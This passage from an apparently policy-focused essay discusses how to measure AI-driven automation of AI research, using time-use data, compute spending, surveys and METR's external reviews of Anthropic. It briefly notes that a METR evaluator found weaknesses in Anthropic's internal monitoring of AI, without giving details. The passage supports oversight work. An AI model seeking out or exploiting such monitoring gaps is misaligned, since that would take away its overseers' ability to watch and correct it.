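Data on how employees spend their time would supply figures missing from several of the estimates above. Kwa's, for example, depends on a guess about how much time researchers used to spend coding. The data could also distinguish a company whose staff supervise every task from one in which AI does half the tasks alone. Employees can answer "What were you doing at 3 p.m.?" more reliably than "How long would this have taken without AI?" because they don't have to imagine working without the tools. But the most useful baseline is from before people had agents, and a company that didn't record it then can only ask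 employees to remember.

Capital's share of spending is harder to distort, because companies already keep accounts and auditors check them, but its meaning is less clear. Suppose the imaginary company spends $1 billion on research salaries and $2 billion on computing power, then doubles its spending on computing power. Capital's share rises from 67% to 80%, whether the new chips run agents that do researchers' work or larger experiments that people designed. The company would have to report spending on internal agents separately for the figure to be much use in measuring automation.

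In its review of the February report, METR similarly suggested that Anthropic consider tracking algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on different research inputs, to detect progress earlier than a survey would. Together, these measures could show whether a company is getting more improvement from each unit of research effort or only buying more effort. Companies may be reluctant to publish either, since rivals would learn about their budgets and technical lead.

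Surveys would remain useful if an outside organization ran them, as Greenblatt suggests. Wording the questions neutrally and treating all unclear answers the same way would have avoided several of METR's objections to the 16-person survey. Employees could still misjudge their own productivity, so a standard survey would be more reliable for comparing companies, or tracking one company over time, than for measuring the true uplift.

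Toner and colleagues concluded that people may still disagree even with more data. Companies and their critics could reduce this disagreement by stating beforehand which results would change their minds. Anthropic has partly done this by setting an 85% threshold for CoBench, although it also runs the test itself.

### Evaluators inside companies

Outside reviewers currently see only what a company chooses to show them. METR began its official review of the February report on March 6 and published the review on May 8. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it removed nothing from the review. METR has acknowledged that in an earlier review it had to assume many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

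The terms of outside review have improved somewhat. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks of AI that companies use internally, and the participating companies had no right to approve its publication. But METR says it did not design this pilot assessment to provide robust accountability.

Evaluators working inside a company could see more of the evidence, and see it sooner. They could read the raw survey answers, time people as they do tasks, and test models such as Model 2 before outsiders know those models exist. They could also check whether improvements are correctly attributed to AI by following a sample of them from the first idea to the finished model and recording which steps a person took. A METR staff member with this kind of access tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about.

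Giving evaluators access would not by itself make their results public. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's October assessment. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to return next year also has a reason to be lenient. Contracts could limit redactions to security and trade secrets, and let the evaluator state publicly whether the redacted material supports the conclusion.
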